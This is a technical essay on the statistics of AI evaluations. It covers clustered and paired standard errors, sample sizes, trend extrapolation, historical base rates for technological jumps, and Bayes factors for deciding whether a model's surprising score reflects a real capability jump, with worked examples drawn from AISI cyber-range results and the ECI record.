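The basic formula also assumes that success on one question has nothing to do with success on another. Reading tests break this assumption by asking several questions about the same passage, because a model that misunderstands the passage will probably get several of them wrong. Such a group of related questions is a cluster. If each cluster holds m questions whose scores have correlation r, the variance of the average grows by a factor of

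1 + (m − 1)r

Miller measured the effect of clustering with Anthropic models. MGSM consists of 250 school mathematics problems, each in ten languages. The standard error was 0.86 points when he treated all 2,500 questions as independent and 1.62 when he treated each problem as a cluster. The variance was therefore 3.5 times as large, which corresponds to a correlation of only about 0.28 between versions of the same problem. On DROP, which has 9,622 questions about 588 passages, clustering by passage tripled the standard error, so the test was about as precise as one with 1,000 independent questions.

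Miller's correction needs a fair number of clusters to work. Bowyer and colleagues found that it still gave intervals that were too narrow on small tests, and that a Bayesian model with a separate success rate for each cluster did better. Underestimating the noise in this way may be common. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites an estimate by Messing that the standard errors in typical evaluations are 40 to 60% too small, which would make the true ones roughly 1.7 to 2.5 times as large as reported.

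### Comparing two models on the same questions

When two models answer different sets of questions, one may simply get the easier set. The variances of their scores add up:

standard error of the difference = √(SE_A² + SE_B²)

If two models answer the same questions, an easy set raises both scores, so much of the luck cancels out in the difference between them. Suppose models A and B answer the same 200 questions. Both solve 90 of them, neither solves 64, A alone solves 30 and B alone solves 16. A scores 60% and B scores 53%. Treating the scores as independent gives a standard error of 4.9 points for the 7-point difference. Working from the difference on each question gives 3.4 points, because the 154 questions with the same result for both models give no evidence of which one is better.

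Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared more than 100,000 pairs of models in this way. On most benchmarks, the standard error of the paired difference was about as large as that of one model's score, instead of 1.4 times as large. Wang also found that the variation in answers usually contributed more to the paired difference than the choice of questions did. Averaging several attempts is therefore especially useful here. On HumanEval, a coding test with 164 questions, Wang gives these typical thresholds for a significant difference between two models that score around 50%:

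| Comparison | Difference needed |
|---|---|
| Different questions, one attempt | 11 points |
| Different questions, averaged attempts | 8 points |
| Same questions, one attempt | 8 points |
| Same questions, averaged attempts | 2 to 4 points |

An evaluator who plans to compare a model with a surprising score to its predecessor should keep both models' results for every question, because two published averages aren't enough for a paired analysis.

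### How many questions a comparison needs

A threshold for significance isn't the same as a good chance of reaching it. If the true difference sits exactly at the threshold, the test will miss it about half the time. Power is the probability that a test detects a difference that really exists, and researchers usually aim for 80%. With separate question sets and one attempt per question, each model needs

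n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 sets the false positive rate at 5%, and the 0.84 sets the power at 80%. Telling 60% from 65% takes 7.85 × 0.4675 / 0.0025, or about 1,470 questions per model. With 43 questions per model, the true difference would have to be about 30 points to be detected with the same power.

Fewer questions are needed if both models answer the same ones and attempt each several times. Miller's version of the formula replaces the term in square brackets with the variance of the paired difference. In his example, the two models' success rates across questions have a correlation of 0.5, and each model answers every question ten times, which reduces that variance to 0.144. About 450 shared questions would then be enough to detect the same 5-point difference. All these figures are for one planned comparison, and checking many benchmarks or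 repeating the comparison produces more false positives.

### Three successes in ten, then six in ten

Some of the most closely watched tests have far fewer attempts than this. "The Last Ones", AISI's simulation of an attack on a corporate network, has 32 steps, from scouting the network to full takeover. AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete it. In April 2026, AISI reported in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all the steps, succeeding in 3 of 10 runs with a budget of 100 million tokens each. In May, AISI reported that a newer checkpoint (saved version) of the same model had completed them in 6 of 10.

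Fisher's exact test gives the probability of a split at least this uneven if both checkpoints had the same success rate. The nine successes can fall among the 20 runs in 167,960 ways, all equally probable if the checkpoints don't differ. In 62,120 of them, one checkpoint or the other gets three successes or fewer. The two-sided p-value is 62,120 / 167,960, or about 0.37, which is far from significant.

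The Bayesian calculation looks much more favourable. With uniform priors, the earlier checkpoint's success rate follows Beta(4, 8) and the later checkpoint's follows Beta(7, 5). The probability that the later checkpoint has the higher rate is 0.90.

Both figures are correct, because they measure different things. The 0.37 is the probability of a split at least this uneven, in either direction, if nothing had changed. The 0.90 is the probability of an improvement of any size, given the results and the priors. Subtracting 0.37 from 1 doesn't give the probability of an improvement.

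The two methods are closer than they look. Fisher's test counts uneven splits in both directions, and counting only those that favour the later checkpoint halves the p-value to 0.185. Bowyer and colleagues point to a result by Altham that this one-sided value equals a Bayesian probability of no improvement under very conservative priors. Using those priors here is equivalent to adding one imaginary success to the earlier checkpoint's results and one imaginary failure to the later one's. The probability of an improvement is then 0.815. Using uniform priors instead is equivalent to adding one success and one failure to each checkpoint's results, which raises the probability to 0.90. The choice of prior makes a visible difference because each checkpoint has only ten runs.

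The 0.90 also assumes that the rates differ at least slightly, because two independent uniform priors rule out exact equality. To allow for the checkpoints being equally good, we can compare the two possibilities directly. If the rates are separate, each count from 0 to 10 has probability 1/11, so the observed pair has probability 1/121, or 0.0083. If both checkpoints share one unknown rate, the probability is 0.0071. The Bayes factor in favour of a difference is therefore only 1.16. Starting from even odds that anything changed, the probability of an improvement is 48%.

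Telling a true success rate of 30% from one of 60% with 80% power would take about 40 runs of each checkpoint. Even then, the runs would only show how well each checkpoint attacks one network, and the ranking might be different on another. Counting steps instead of completed attacks uses more of the data (the earlier checkpoint averaged 22 of 32 steps, against 16 for Claude Opus 4.6). But the steps in a run aren't independent, because a run that gets stuck early can't complete the later ones.

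Evidence beyond these ten runs strengthens the case for a real improvement. The newer checkpoint was also the first model to complete AISI's other simulated network, "Cooling Tower", which it did in 3 of 10 runs. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks into an index and put the later version well above an early one. AISI's simulations are among those benchmarks, so the index isn't fully independent confirmation.

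### Why more questions don't remove the scatter

A thousand more runs would pin down a checkpoint's success rate on "The Last Ones" almost exactly. They wouldn't show whether the model is unusually far above the trend, because the scatter also includes real differences between models. If the sources of scatter are independent, their variances add up too:

scatter² = sampling error² + differences within a developer's series² + differences between developers and sizes²

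The invented index from earlier has a sampling error of 1 point and a scatter of 3. The other two terms might be 2 points each, since the squares of the three terms add up to the square of the scatter (1 + 4 + 4 = 9). Ten times as many questions would reduce the sampling variance from 1 to 0.1, but the scatter only from 3 to 2.85. Restricting the trend to models of one size from one developer would reduce the scatter to 2.2 by removing one of the 2-point terms. So once the tests are reasonably large, choosing comparable models reduces the scatter more than adding questions does.

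A model's size can also shift its expected score. Suppose a developer's large models usually score 4 points above the trend line and its small ones 4 points below. If the next large model scores 6 points above the line, only 2 of those points are surprising. An evaluator can fit a separate line for each size, or include size as a variable in a single fit.

Part of the sampling error cancels out along the trend, just as it does between two models. If every model in the series answered the same questions and those questions happened to be easy, all the scores are somewhat too high, and so is the trend line. Adding the full standard error to a scatter estimated from past residuals would be a worse mistake, because those residuals already include the earlier models' sampling error. An extra allowance makes sense only if the new model's test was much noisier than the earlier ones.

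### Estimating the scatter from eight models

The usual estimate of the scatter comes from the residuals of the fitted line:

scatter = √(sum of squared residuals / (n − 2))

The divisor is n − 2 because fitting the line's slope and height to the points brings the line closer to them. Suppose the invented developer has released eight models at equal intervals, with residuals of 3, −5, 1, 1, −1, 3, −3 and 1. The squared residuals add up to 56, so the scatter is √(56 / 6), or about 3.1 points.

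Eight points give only a rough estimate of the true scatter. If the residuals are independent and follow a bell curve, the 95% interval for the scatter runs from 2.0 to 6.7. A new score 6 points above the line could therefore be anywhere from about 0.9 to 3 times the true scatter. A single unlucky release can also greatly increase the estimate. Here the model at −5 contributes 25 of the 56 in the sum of squared residuals, and without it the developer would seem much more predictable.

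The assumption that the residuals are independent is also doubtful. Successive models from one developer often share data and methods, so their residuals may come in runs above or below the line. Eight such residuals carry less information than eight independent ones. Evaluators can get more data by pooling residuals from other developers' series, but this assumes that the residuals vary by about the same amount for each developer. It is sensible to repeat the calculation with a scatter of, say, 2, 3 and 6 to see whether the conclusion changes.

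### What extrapolation adds

The new model lies beyond the end of the fitted line, where any error in the slope has the most room to grow. For a release at time x₀, the typical prediction error is

prediction error = scatter × √(1 + 1/n + (x₀ − x̄)² / Σ(x − x̄)²)

where x̄ is the average date of the earlier releases. The 1 stands for the new model's own scatter, the 1/n for the uncertain height of the line and the last term for its uncertain slope. For the ninth release in the example, the square root is √(1 + 0.125 + 0.482) = 1.27, so the prediction error is 3.9 points. For the twelfth, it would be 4.8.

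A residual of 6 is then only 1.5 times the prediction error. Because the scatter is itself an estimate, the probability comes from Student's t-distribution, which has fatter tails than the bell curve. If the old trend still holds, the ninth model has about a 9% chance of landing at least 6 points above the line. Comparing 6 with the scatter alone and using the bell curve would give 2.5%. That ignores the uncertainty in the line and the scatter, and makes the score look more than three times as rare as it is. With only four earlier models and the same estimated scatter, the 95% range for the next score would extend about 20 points either side of the line.

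Published trends carry the same kind of uncertainty. AISI estimated that the length of cybersecurity tasks that the best models complete with 80% reliability had doubled every 4.7 months before Mythos Preview. Refitting the trend with any one model left out gave doubling times between 4.1 and 5.0 months. In the year after the last data point, task length would grow by a factor of 7.6 at the faster pace and 5.3 at the slower one. This is a useful check on whether the slope depends heavily on a single release, but the resulting range isn't a confidence interval and will usually be narrower than one.

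Epoch AI estimated in its cyber result that the later version of Mythos Preview was 7 months ahead of the trend, with a 90% interval from 3 to 13 months. The model was probably ahead, but the size of its lead is uncertain by a factor of about four. Some of that uncertainty comes from measuring the lead in months, which requires dividing the residual by an estimated slope.

All of these calculations assume that the trend is straight. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fitted four shapes to METR's time horizons and found that they described the past about equally well. A straight line on the logarithmic scale put the first one-month horizon in September 2028, while an accelerating curve put it in November 2027. Their predictions for the next release should differ much less, but even a small difference can matter. If a curve that bends upward fits the eight invented scores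 as well as the line does and predicts 3 points more for the ninth, then the ninth score is only 3 points above the prediction instead of 6.

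## How often do jumps happen? Choosing a base rate

How likely it is that the ninth model's score reflects a jump depends partly on how often jumps happen, just as what we could conclude from the wet lawn depended on how often it rains. So even if the old trend would produce a score that high only 9% of the time, that doesn't mean a jump is 91% likely. The base rate is the frequency of jumps of a given size in comparable series, per year or per release. Nobody has a good one for AI. Evaluators can estimate one from the history of other technologies or from AI's own short record, but the two give very different numbers.

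### A search for abrupt progress

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) went looking for sudden leaps in the history of technology to get a baseline for AI, and the research group behind it kept updating the results until 2020. As AI Impacts (2019) explains in an account of its methods, the group collected about ninety suggestions. It asked on Facebook and Quora, offered a bounty, and searched Google for images of abrupt graphs. For the cases it pursued, it chose something measurable, such as the pounds of cotton one person could clean in a day, and gathered the record values over time. The size of a jump is then

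jump in years = (new record − last record) / past progress per year − years since the last record

Suppose the last record, set five years ago, was 600 units, and progress had been running at 2 units a year. A new record of 800 represents 100 years of progress at that rate. Subtracting the five years that passed makes it a 95-year jump. Because of this subtraction, a field that makes no progress for a century and then catches up all at once doesn't count as having jumped.

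The researchers treated each trend as linear or exponential, whichever seemed to fit, and reconsidered the choice as new points came in. They called a jump substantial if it was worth at least ten years of earlier progress and large if it was worth at least a hundred. The formula doesn't account for scatter, so they also judged by eye whether each jump clearly departed from the earlier trend. If it did, they called it robust.

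They examined 38 trends in 21 areas. Twenty of the trends had at least one substantial jump, and 15 had at least one large one. Of the 88 jumps in total, 39 were large, but only 14 were both large and robust. Ten events produced those 14:

| Event | What jumped | Years of earlier progress |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser | Height of the tallest structure | over 1,000 |
| SS Great Eastern | Ship size | about 400 |
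| First transatlantic telegraph | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 1,335 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight | Speed of a military payload across the Atlantic | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge | Longest bridge span | over 100 |
| Nuclear weapons | Energy per weight of explosive | about 7,000 |
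| Paris Gun | Altitude reached | 227 |
| First intercontinental missile | Speed of a military payload across the Atlantic | about 500 |
| YBa₂Cu₃O₇ | Warmest superconductor | 140 |

Some of these jumps came from smooth progress that the metric had hidden. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, notes that planes became faster bit by bit after 1903, but couldn't set a transatlantic speed record until they could fly about 1,600 miles. The first plane to do so, in 1919, added sixteen years of speed gains to the record at once. All-or-nothing scoring similarly hides gradual progress on a benchmark, because a model gets no credit until its whole answer is correct.

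The size of a jump can also depend heavily on the curve fitted to the earlier trend. The Great Eastern was about 400 years ahead of a linear or exponential trend in ship size. But the Royal Navy's ships had been growing along something closer to a hyperbola, a curve that bends upward ever more steeply, and the Great Eastern was only 11 to 13 years ahead of that curve.

The two AI trends in the collection had no substantial jumps. The best chess program's rating never jumped ten years ahead of its trend between 1984 and 2018. AlexNet, the neural network whose 2012 win in an image-recognition contest helped start the deep learning boom, was only a few years ahead of its trend, which was very short.

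Grace counted 15 trends whose rate of progress changed sharply, and in 14 of them at least one such change coincided with a jump. She infers that further fast progress is much more likely than usual after a jump, though she calls this a quick observation that needs checking. But if each of those 14 trends had one such coincidence, only about one in six of the 88 jumps came with a sharp change in the rate of progress. An established jump is therefore a reason to raise the probability of such a change, but not to assume one.

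### Why the result is only an upper bound

AI Impacts found that the average trend had 0.001 large, robust jumps per year, or one every thousand years. It calls its findings a loose upper bound on the frequency of jumps in similar trends, because it deliberately picked cases that looked abrupt.

Suppose, for example, that 50 out of 1,000 trends contain a jump. People remember dramatic stories, so they suggest 30 of the 50 trends with jumps and only 60 of the other 950. A third of the suggested trends then contain a jump, although the true share is 5%. Nobody can recover the true share from the suggested trends without knowing how strongly people favoured the dramatic cases.

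The bound may not hold, because AI Impacts examined some trends for only part of their history and may have missed jumps. The figure of 0.001 also depends on giving every trend equal weight. Pooling the years of all the trends gives about 0.0002, mostly because a few trends span thousands of years with hardly any data.

The kind of trend matters even more. Sixteen of the 38 trends tracked a feature of a product, such as the length of a bridge or the size of a ship, and averaged 4.6 substantial jumps each. Six tracked something closer to a product's overall performance and averaged 0.3 each, and none of those jumps was large. A broad capability index is probably more like the second group, while a benchmark for one peculiar skill is probably more like the first. Six trends are too few to support a firm conclusion, but the average for all 38 may well be too high a base rate for an index like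 the ECI.

### Fifty technologies from a ready-made list

Nuño Sempere, a forecaster, tried to avoid the selection problem by taking 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list of histories of technology, whose editors presumably weren't thinking about jumps. The technologies include aviation, condoms, candle making and perpetual motion machines. Sempere read briefly about each one, mostly on Wikipedia, and judged that 19 had a jump, 13 might have had one and 18 probably hadn't. He rated 12 of the jumps as big, so 24% of the 50 technologies had a big jump.

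This sample is much less biased, but the measurements are weaker. Sempere didn't require data for a trend, because he wanted to include jumps that nobody had quantified. He acknowledged that someone interested in jumps might see too many of them. He guessed that a closer investigation would confirm a third of his big jumps as large and robust, which leaves 4 of the 50 technologies, or 8%.

AI Impacts replied that this was reasonable but possibly too high. In the group's own investigation, people suggested candidates, a quick look removed the weak ones, and measurement removed more. Of the trends the group measured, 32% had a large, robust jump. Sempere's 24% seemed to correspond to the steps before measurement, as the share of all technologies that would look promising enough to measure. Multiplying the two shares again gives about 8%.

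The main concern in the reply was that an entry such as "robotics" covers many separate trends, so it will probably contain a jump somewhere even if jumps are very rare in each trend. Sempere checked this by splitting his list into broad and narrow entries, and found big jumps in 24% of each. That is evidence against the concern, but with only 12 big jumps across both groups, he could easily have missed a real difference.

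### Do heavily funded fields jump less?

In 2021, Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two longtime AI risk researchers, debated at length whether AI would transform the world gradually or abruptly. Their debate covered much more than benchmark scores, but it bears on which historical cases an evaluator should count.

Christiano argues that if something is obviously valuable, many people will work on it and try many approaches. They will find the easy improvements early, so a single new idea rarely adds much. New approaches usually start out worse than the old ones, and in a big field investors notice them well before they overtake. He therefore expects progress in fields with lots of spending to be gradual by most measures, and expects AI progress to become less jumpy as the field grows. Jumps happen mainly in small fields. For example, few people were working on aeroplanes when the Wright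 brothers flew, because the first planes were nearly useless.

Christiano tested the argument on Go, where DeepMind's programs had surprised people. Go programs had been improving by about 200 Elo points a year (Elo is a rating based on wins and losses). DeepMind's AlphaZero was about 3,200 points above the programs of 2012, a gain that would have taken 16 years at that rate but took about five. After allowing for extra hardware and inflated ratings, Christiano estimated that AlphaZero was roughly ten years ahead of schedule, which would just about make it a substantial jump by AI Impacts' definition. He attributed the jump to how little anyone had previously invested in Go.

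Yudkowsky thought such explanations were too easy to produce after the fact. He imagined a sceptic comparing gradualism to the rule that a coin always lands heads on "heady" occasions, where identifying a heady occasion includes looking at the coin. He also suspected that people who like smooth graphs seek out industries that have them. He thought world output is smooth because it adds up so many separate things.

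Yudkowsky argues that an invention's effect can depend on crossing a threshold. An invention can contain 95% of its successor's ideas and have almost none of its successor's effect. For example, an almost critical nuclear pile may exist an hour before one that sustains a chain reaction, but that doesn't make the consequences gradual. Yudkowsky didn't offer a competing estimate of how often jumps happen, and said he made little use of base rates for advanced AI, which he expects to differ from earlier technologies.

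Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who shared much of Christiano's view, had used a starting probability of about 5% for a drastic jump as AI reached human level. Sempere objected that his own sample gave 24%. Shah accepted 24% as reasonable for a big jump at *some* point in a field's history, but replied that his 5% was for one particular moment, so the two numbers can easily both be right.

Christiano's argument is more useful to an evaluator with one surprising score, provided the evaluator decides how crowded the field is before seeing the result. Developers spend heavily on general capability, so jumps should be rarer on a broad index than on a test of a neglected skill. Yudkowsky's argument is a good reason not to assume that the consequences of AI progress will be gradual just because an index rises smoothly.

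The two also agreed on a small test, which Christiano set out in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*. He gave an AI system an 8% chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and Yudkowsky gave it at least 16%. Experimental models from Google and OpenAI scored high enough for gold that year, which favours Yudkowsky by a Bayes factor of about 2. But the result is weak evidence of a jump. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that the five problems the models solved were no harder than ones AI could already solve, while the sixth was far beyond any system. Steady progress, faster than Christiano expected, could have produced the same result.

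### Counting AI's own steps

Epoch AI keeps a table of the models that set a new record on the ECI. From GPT-4 in March 2023 to GPT-5.5 Pro about three years later, the record rose in 22 steps. Two steps, OpenAI's o1-preview and o1 in late 2024, were about six points each, and no other step exceeded three. The rates below are simple arithmetic on this table, and Epoch AI hasn't published them as base rates.

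Two jumps in 22 steps is a rate of 9%, with a 95% Wilson interval from 2.5% to 28%. Even this wide interval assumes that the steps are independent, which is doubtful because both models came from the same advance, training a model to reason at length before it answers. If they count as one jump, the rate is one in 21, or about 5%, with an interval from 1% to 23%, and the jump is about 12 points instead of six.

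The table leaves out releases that didn't set a record. If developers released three comparable models for each record, the two big steps came from 66 releases, a rate of 3% per release. The table also leaves out jumps by developers who were catching up, such as a company that went from far behind the leader to just below it.

A step between records isn't a residual either, because it includes the progress expected from the trend. Suppose the frontier had been rising by one point a month. o1 came about three months after o1-preview, so the trend would account for about three of its six points. A three-point step after two weeks would be nearly as surprising, but it is counted as ordinary progress. It would be better to fit a trend to the earlier scores at each release and record how far above it the new model scored.

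Epoch AI refits all ECI scores together, so a step can also shrink or grow between editions of the table. No step lies between three and six points, so a threshold of 4.5 gives the same count even if the scores move by a point. A threshold of exactly six might miss one of the two larger steps. The choice of threshold is still a little suspect, because it comes from looking at the results.

The hardest problem is that large steps aren't necessarily jumps in capability. Some could be outliers or artefacts, and the two in late 2024 might mark the start of a faster pace. Only a test of the whole series can settle whether the pace changed. If neither step was a jump, the count falls to zero in 22, but a true rate as high as 12% would still give at least a 5% chance of seeing none.

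### From a share of trends to a rate

"24% of technologies had a big jump" doesn't say how likely one is this year. The conversion needs the length of time over which the jumps could have happened. If jumps occur at a constant rate, the share f of trends with at least one jump in T years is

f = 1 − e^(−rate × T), so rate = −ln(1 − f) / T

Suppose each technology on Sempere's list was observed for 150 years. The rate is then 0.274 / 150, or about 0.18% a year. If the technologies differ a lot in age, it's better to divide the number of jumps by the total years observed across all technologies, including those that never jumped.

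Leaving those out gives a much higher figure. Sempere excluded printing as too old and found that the other technologies with big jumps took 88 years on average to have one, counting from 1750 or their invention, whichever was later. This suggests a rate of about 1% a year, but only for technologies that will jump at some point. He therefore multiplied it by the share of technologies he expected to have a large, robust jump, roughly 10%, which gives 0.1% a year. For AI, he raised both numbers, to a 30% chance of ever having such a jump and 2% a year if so, which gives 0.6% a year. He said he reached this figure by judgement.

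The rate per release is 1 − e^(−annual rate / releases per year). With four releases a year, Sempere's 0.1% a year becomes 0.025% per release.

This assumes that jumps depend on how much time passes, but they may depend on the number of attempts instead. AI Impacts also reports that 1.4% of new data points were large, robust jumps. Applying that figure to releases gives a 1.4% chance of a jump per release, 56 times the chance obtained by converting the group's yearly rate of 0.1% to a rate per release. The two differ because the records in the trends it studied tended to be many years apart, while AI developers release models every few months.

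The right unit to count depends on what produces jumps. A new bridge or ship was usually a new design, so each one was a fresh chance to do something unusual. A new AI release may come from a new training run or be a light revision of an existing model, and a developer that turns one training run into five releases hasn't had five chances. Counting new training runs is therefore more sensible than counting releases or months, although outsiders can't always tell which releases come from a new run.

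An industry-wide rate also has to be divided among developers and their models. Two big steps in three years is 0.67 a year for the whole industry. If three developers were equally likely to produce them and each trained four new models a year, the chance per model would be between 5% and 6%.

### A rate needs a size

| Series | What counts as a jump | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts' 38 trends | At least 100 years of earlier progress, robust | 0.1% a year |
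| Sempere's 50 technologies | Big, in his judgement | 0.18% a year, if each had 150 years |
| ECI records | About six points | 67% a year |

(The last rate is an expected number of jumps. The chance of at least one in a year is 49%.)

The rates differ by a factor of several hundred, mostly because they count very different things. AI Impacts found that book production doubled every 104 years before the printing press, so ten years of progress at that pace is a 7% increase. METR's time horizons doubled about every four months, so ten years of progress would be 30 doublings, or a factor of a billion. For a ten-year jump from a model with a 12-hour horizon, the next model would need a horizon of more than a million years.

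No release is going to do that, so the historical rate of large jumps is little help in estimating the rate of the jumps evaluators argue over, which are worth months of progress. It isn't an upper bound on that rate either, because AI Impacts didn't count jumps of less than ten years. In the discussion of Sempere's sample, one participant estimated that even a secret trillion-dollar AI project would be slightly less than four years ahead of the trend in computing power.

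A base rate should therefore be for a specific jump size, such as six or more ECI points above the trend. For sizes nobody has seen, it has to come from an assumption about how quickly jumps become rarer as they get bigger. If the rate for six points is 9% per record, the rate for 12 points is about 4.5% if doubling the size halves the frequency, and about 1% if doubling cuts it to an eighth. Twenty-two steps are too few to show which assumption is closer to the truth.

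The historical data are at least a reason not to assume that big jumps are vanishingly rare. Raising the threshold from ten years to a hundred only reduced AI Impacts' count of jumps from 88 to 39. If jump sizes followed a bell curve, a tenfold increase in the threshold would usually eliminate nearly all of them.

### Adjusting for a known cause

Grace's cases support raising the rate when a release has an unusual feature that makes a jump more likely, such as a much larger model or a new training method. The first nuclear weapons combined newly discovered physics with a huge increase in spending, and the superconductor in the table belonged to a surprising new class of materials.

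Raising the rate for some releases means lowering it for the others, because the two must average out to the overall rate:

overall rate = share with the cause × rate with it + share without × rate without it

Suppose the overall rate is 9%, and one release in five involves a new training method or a larger class of model. If those releases jump 30% of the time, they account for 6 of the 9 percentage points. The other four-fifths account for the remaining 3 points, so they jump just under 4% of the time. An evaluator who uses 30% for special releases and 9% for ordinary ones assumes more jumps than the record contains.

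The evaluator also has to identify the cause from information that doesn't depend on the score, such as a price list or a statement about training compute. An evaluator who infers a new method from a high score, and then raises the prior probability of a jump because the model used a new method, counts the score twice. The score should enter the calculation only once, through the Bayes factor. A developer's announcement of a "step change" has the same problem if it describes the same benchmark results.

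Model size can also be counted twice. In the invented example, large models usually score 4 points above the trend, and the evaluator can add those 4 points to the prediction. The evaluator then has to estimate the higher jump rate for large models from jumps beyond those 4 points. If the rate came from a count of residuals above the common trend line, the same 4 points would raise both the prediction and the prior.

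A defensible starting point is a 5% chance that one developer's next new model will jump six points on the ECI with no special cause. The record is too short to rule out 1% or 20%, so the calculation should also include those rates.

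## Computing the probability that the jump is real

Suppose a new model scores 6 points above its trend, and the evaluator starts from the 5% base rate for jumps. The prior odds of a jump are then 1 to 19. The evaluator still needs the Bayes factor for a 6-point residual.

### The Bayes factor for one residual

Setting artefacts aside for now, the residual is pure noise if there was no jump. The simplest assumption is that this noise follows a bell curve with mean zero and standard deviation σ, written N(0, σ²). The value of σ has to cover everything that ordinarily moves a score away from the line, including scatter and uncertainty in the line itself.

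If there was a jump, the residual is the size of the jump plus noise. Suppose jump sizes follow a bell curve too, with mean zero and a standard deviation τ of 5 points. The jump and the noise are independent, so their variances add, and the residual follows N(0, σ² + τ²), a lower and wider curve than the one for noise alone.

The height of the curve N(0, s²) at a residual r is

height = e^(−r² / 2s²) / (s√(2π))

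Dividing the height with a jump by the height without one gives

Bayes factor = [σ / √(σ² + τ²)] × exp[(r² / 2) × (1/σ² − 1/(σ² + τ²))]

The first term is always below 1 and penalizes the jump hypothesis for spreading its probability over a wider range of scores. The second term grows with the residual, because high scores are more probable under the wider curve. For σ = 2, the first term is 0.37 and the second is 48.4, so the Bayes factor is 18. The posterior odds are 18 to 19, so the probability that the jump is real is just under 49%.

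The same residual leads to very different conclusions if σ changes:

| σ | Residual divided by σ | Bayes factor | Probability of a jump |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 6.4 million | 99.9997% |
| 1.5 | 4 | 443 | 95.9% |
| 2 | 3 | 18 | 48.6% |
| 2.5 | 2.4 | 4.5 | 19.1% |
| 3 | 2 | 2.2 | 10.5% |
| 4 | 1.5 | 1.2 | 6.1% |

Raising σ by one point lowers the probability that the jump is real from near certainty to about 50%, and raising it by another point makes a real jump improbable. The Bayes factor is this sensitive because σ is squared inside an exponential.

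The first row matches the invented index's sampling error of 1 point, and the fifth matches its scatter of 3 points. An evaluator who uses the sampling error as σ will be practically certain of a jump, while one who uses the scatter will think a jump is about 10% likely. Even 3 points is too small if the line is fitted to only eight earlier models, because the prediction error for the ninth was 3.9 points. With σ at 3.9, the probability of a jump is about 6%, hardly above the base rate.

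### Why three sigma can leave even odds

At σ = 2, the residual is three standard deviations from the line. Noise alone produces a residual at least that large, in either direction, only 0.27% of the time. Many people would call that strong evidence of a real jump, so a 49% probability seems far too low.

In a hypothetical set of 10,000 releases, 500 involve a jump and 9,500 don't. Among the 9,500, noise produces a residual between 5.5 and 6.5 in about 23. Among the 500 with a jump, only about 20 fall in the same range, because jumps vary in size and most produce residuals outside it. A release with a residual of about 6 is therefore one of these 43, and fewer than half of them involve a jump.

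The 0.27% also covers more than the observed result, because it is the probability of a residual of 6 *or more*, including 9s and 12s that noise hardly ever produces. About 84% of the imagined releases at least 6 points above the line jumped. But the evaluator knows that the residual was 6, which is the weakest evidence of a jump in that group.

No other choice of τ would have helped much. Held, Matthews and colleagues (2021), in *Reverse-Bayes methods for evidence assessment and research synthesis*, give the largest Bayes factor that a bell curve of jump sizes centred on zero can produce. In terms of z, the residual divided by σ, it is

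largest Bayes factor = e^(z²/2) / (z√e), for z above 1

For z = 3 this is 18.2, barely more than the 18 from τ = 5. With a prior of 5%, a 3σ residual can't raise the probability of a jump above 49%, whatever spread of jump sizes the evaluator assumes. Reaching 90% requires a residual of at least 3.7σ.

Particle physicists normally claim a discovery only at five sigma, partly because many effects at three or four sigma disappeared when more data came in (Lyons 2013, *Discovering the Significance of 5 sigma*). Lyons argues that a single standard for every search makes little sense, since some effects are far less plausible than others. He suggests thresholds ranging from three sigma, for a way of producing top quarks that the accepted theory already predicted, to more than eight, for neutrinos that travel faster than light.

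Lyons also gives an example in which two results with about the same significance support opposite conclusions. In a first run, physicists expect 1 event from known processes alone and 10 if a new particle exists. They count 10. A second run lasts ten times as long, so the expected counts are 10 and 100, and they count 31. Both results are slightly more than five sigma above the count expected from known processes. The first strongly favours the new particle, but the second favours known processes alone by a factor of about 100 million, because 31 is much closer to 10 than to 100. Similarly, a score far from the old trend supports a jump only to the extent that the score is more probable with a jump than without one.

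### Noise with heavier tails

Large errors are often more common than a bell curve implies. Bailey (2016), in *Not Normal*, collected 41,000 measurements of 3,200 quantities from medicine, physics and comparisons between laboratories, and checked how often two measurements of the same quantity disagreed. If the reported uncertainties were right and errors followed a bell curve, 0.27% of pairs would differ by more than three times their combined uncertainty. The actual share was between 7% and 23%, depending on the field.

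Student's t-distribution fitted these disagreements much better. The lower its degrees of freedom, the more often extreme values occur, and fitting Bailey's main data sets took values of roughly 2 to 3. Those disagreements were measured against reported error bars, whereas an evaluator who estimates σ from past residuals has already included some of the unknown errors. Four degrees of freedom is therefore a reasonable test of how much the tails matter.

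Suppose the noise follows a t-distribution with 4 degrees of freedom and a scale of 2. At 6, its curve is 4.4 times as high as the bell curve with σ = 2, so noise alone is much more likely to produce the score. The Bayes factor falls from 18 to about 4, and the probability of a jump falls from 49% to about 18%. With 2 degrees of freedom, the probability would be about 13%.

The difference grows for more extreme scores. With the bell curve, a residual of 12 would make a jump practically certain. With the t-distribution, the probability is only about 40%, the highest that any single residual can give under these assumptions. Beyond about 12 points, the probability of a jump falls and a freak error becomes more likely again, because a 20-point jump, for example, is very improbable when jump sizes have a standard deviation of 5.

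With eight past residuals, an evaluator can't tell the two kinds of noise apart, because they differ in events that happen at most once in a hundred releases. A claim of 99.99% certainty from one score therefore depends mostly on an untested assumption about which kind of noise is present.

### How large could a jump have been?

The choice of τ = 5 was also an assumption. An evaluator who has no idea how large jumps can be might want to set τ very high, so as not to exclude anything. This turns out to weaken the evidence for a jump. With σ = 2, the results are:

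| τ | Bayes factor | Probability of a jump |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.2 | 10% |
| 2 | 6.7 | 26% |
| 5 | 18 | 49% |
| 10 | 15 | 44% |
| 20 | 8.6 | 31% |
| 50 | 3.6 | 16% |
| 500 | 0.36 | 2% |

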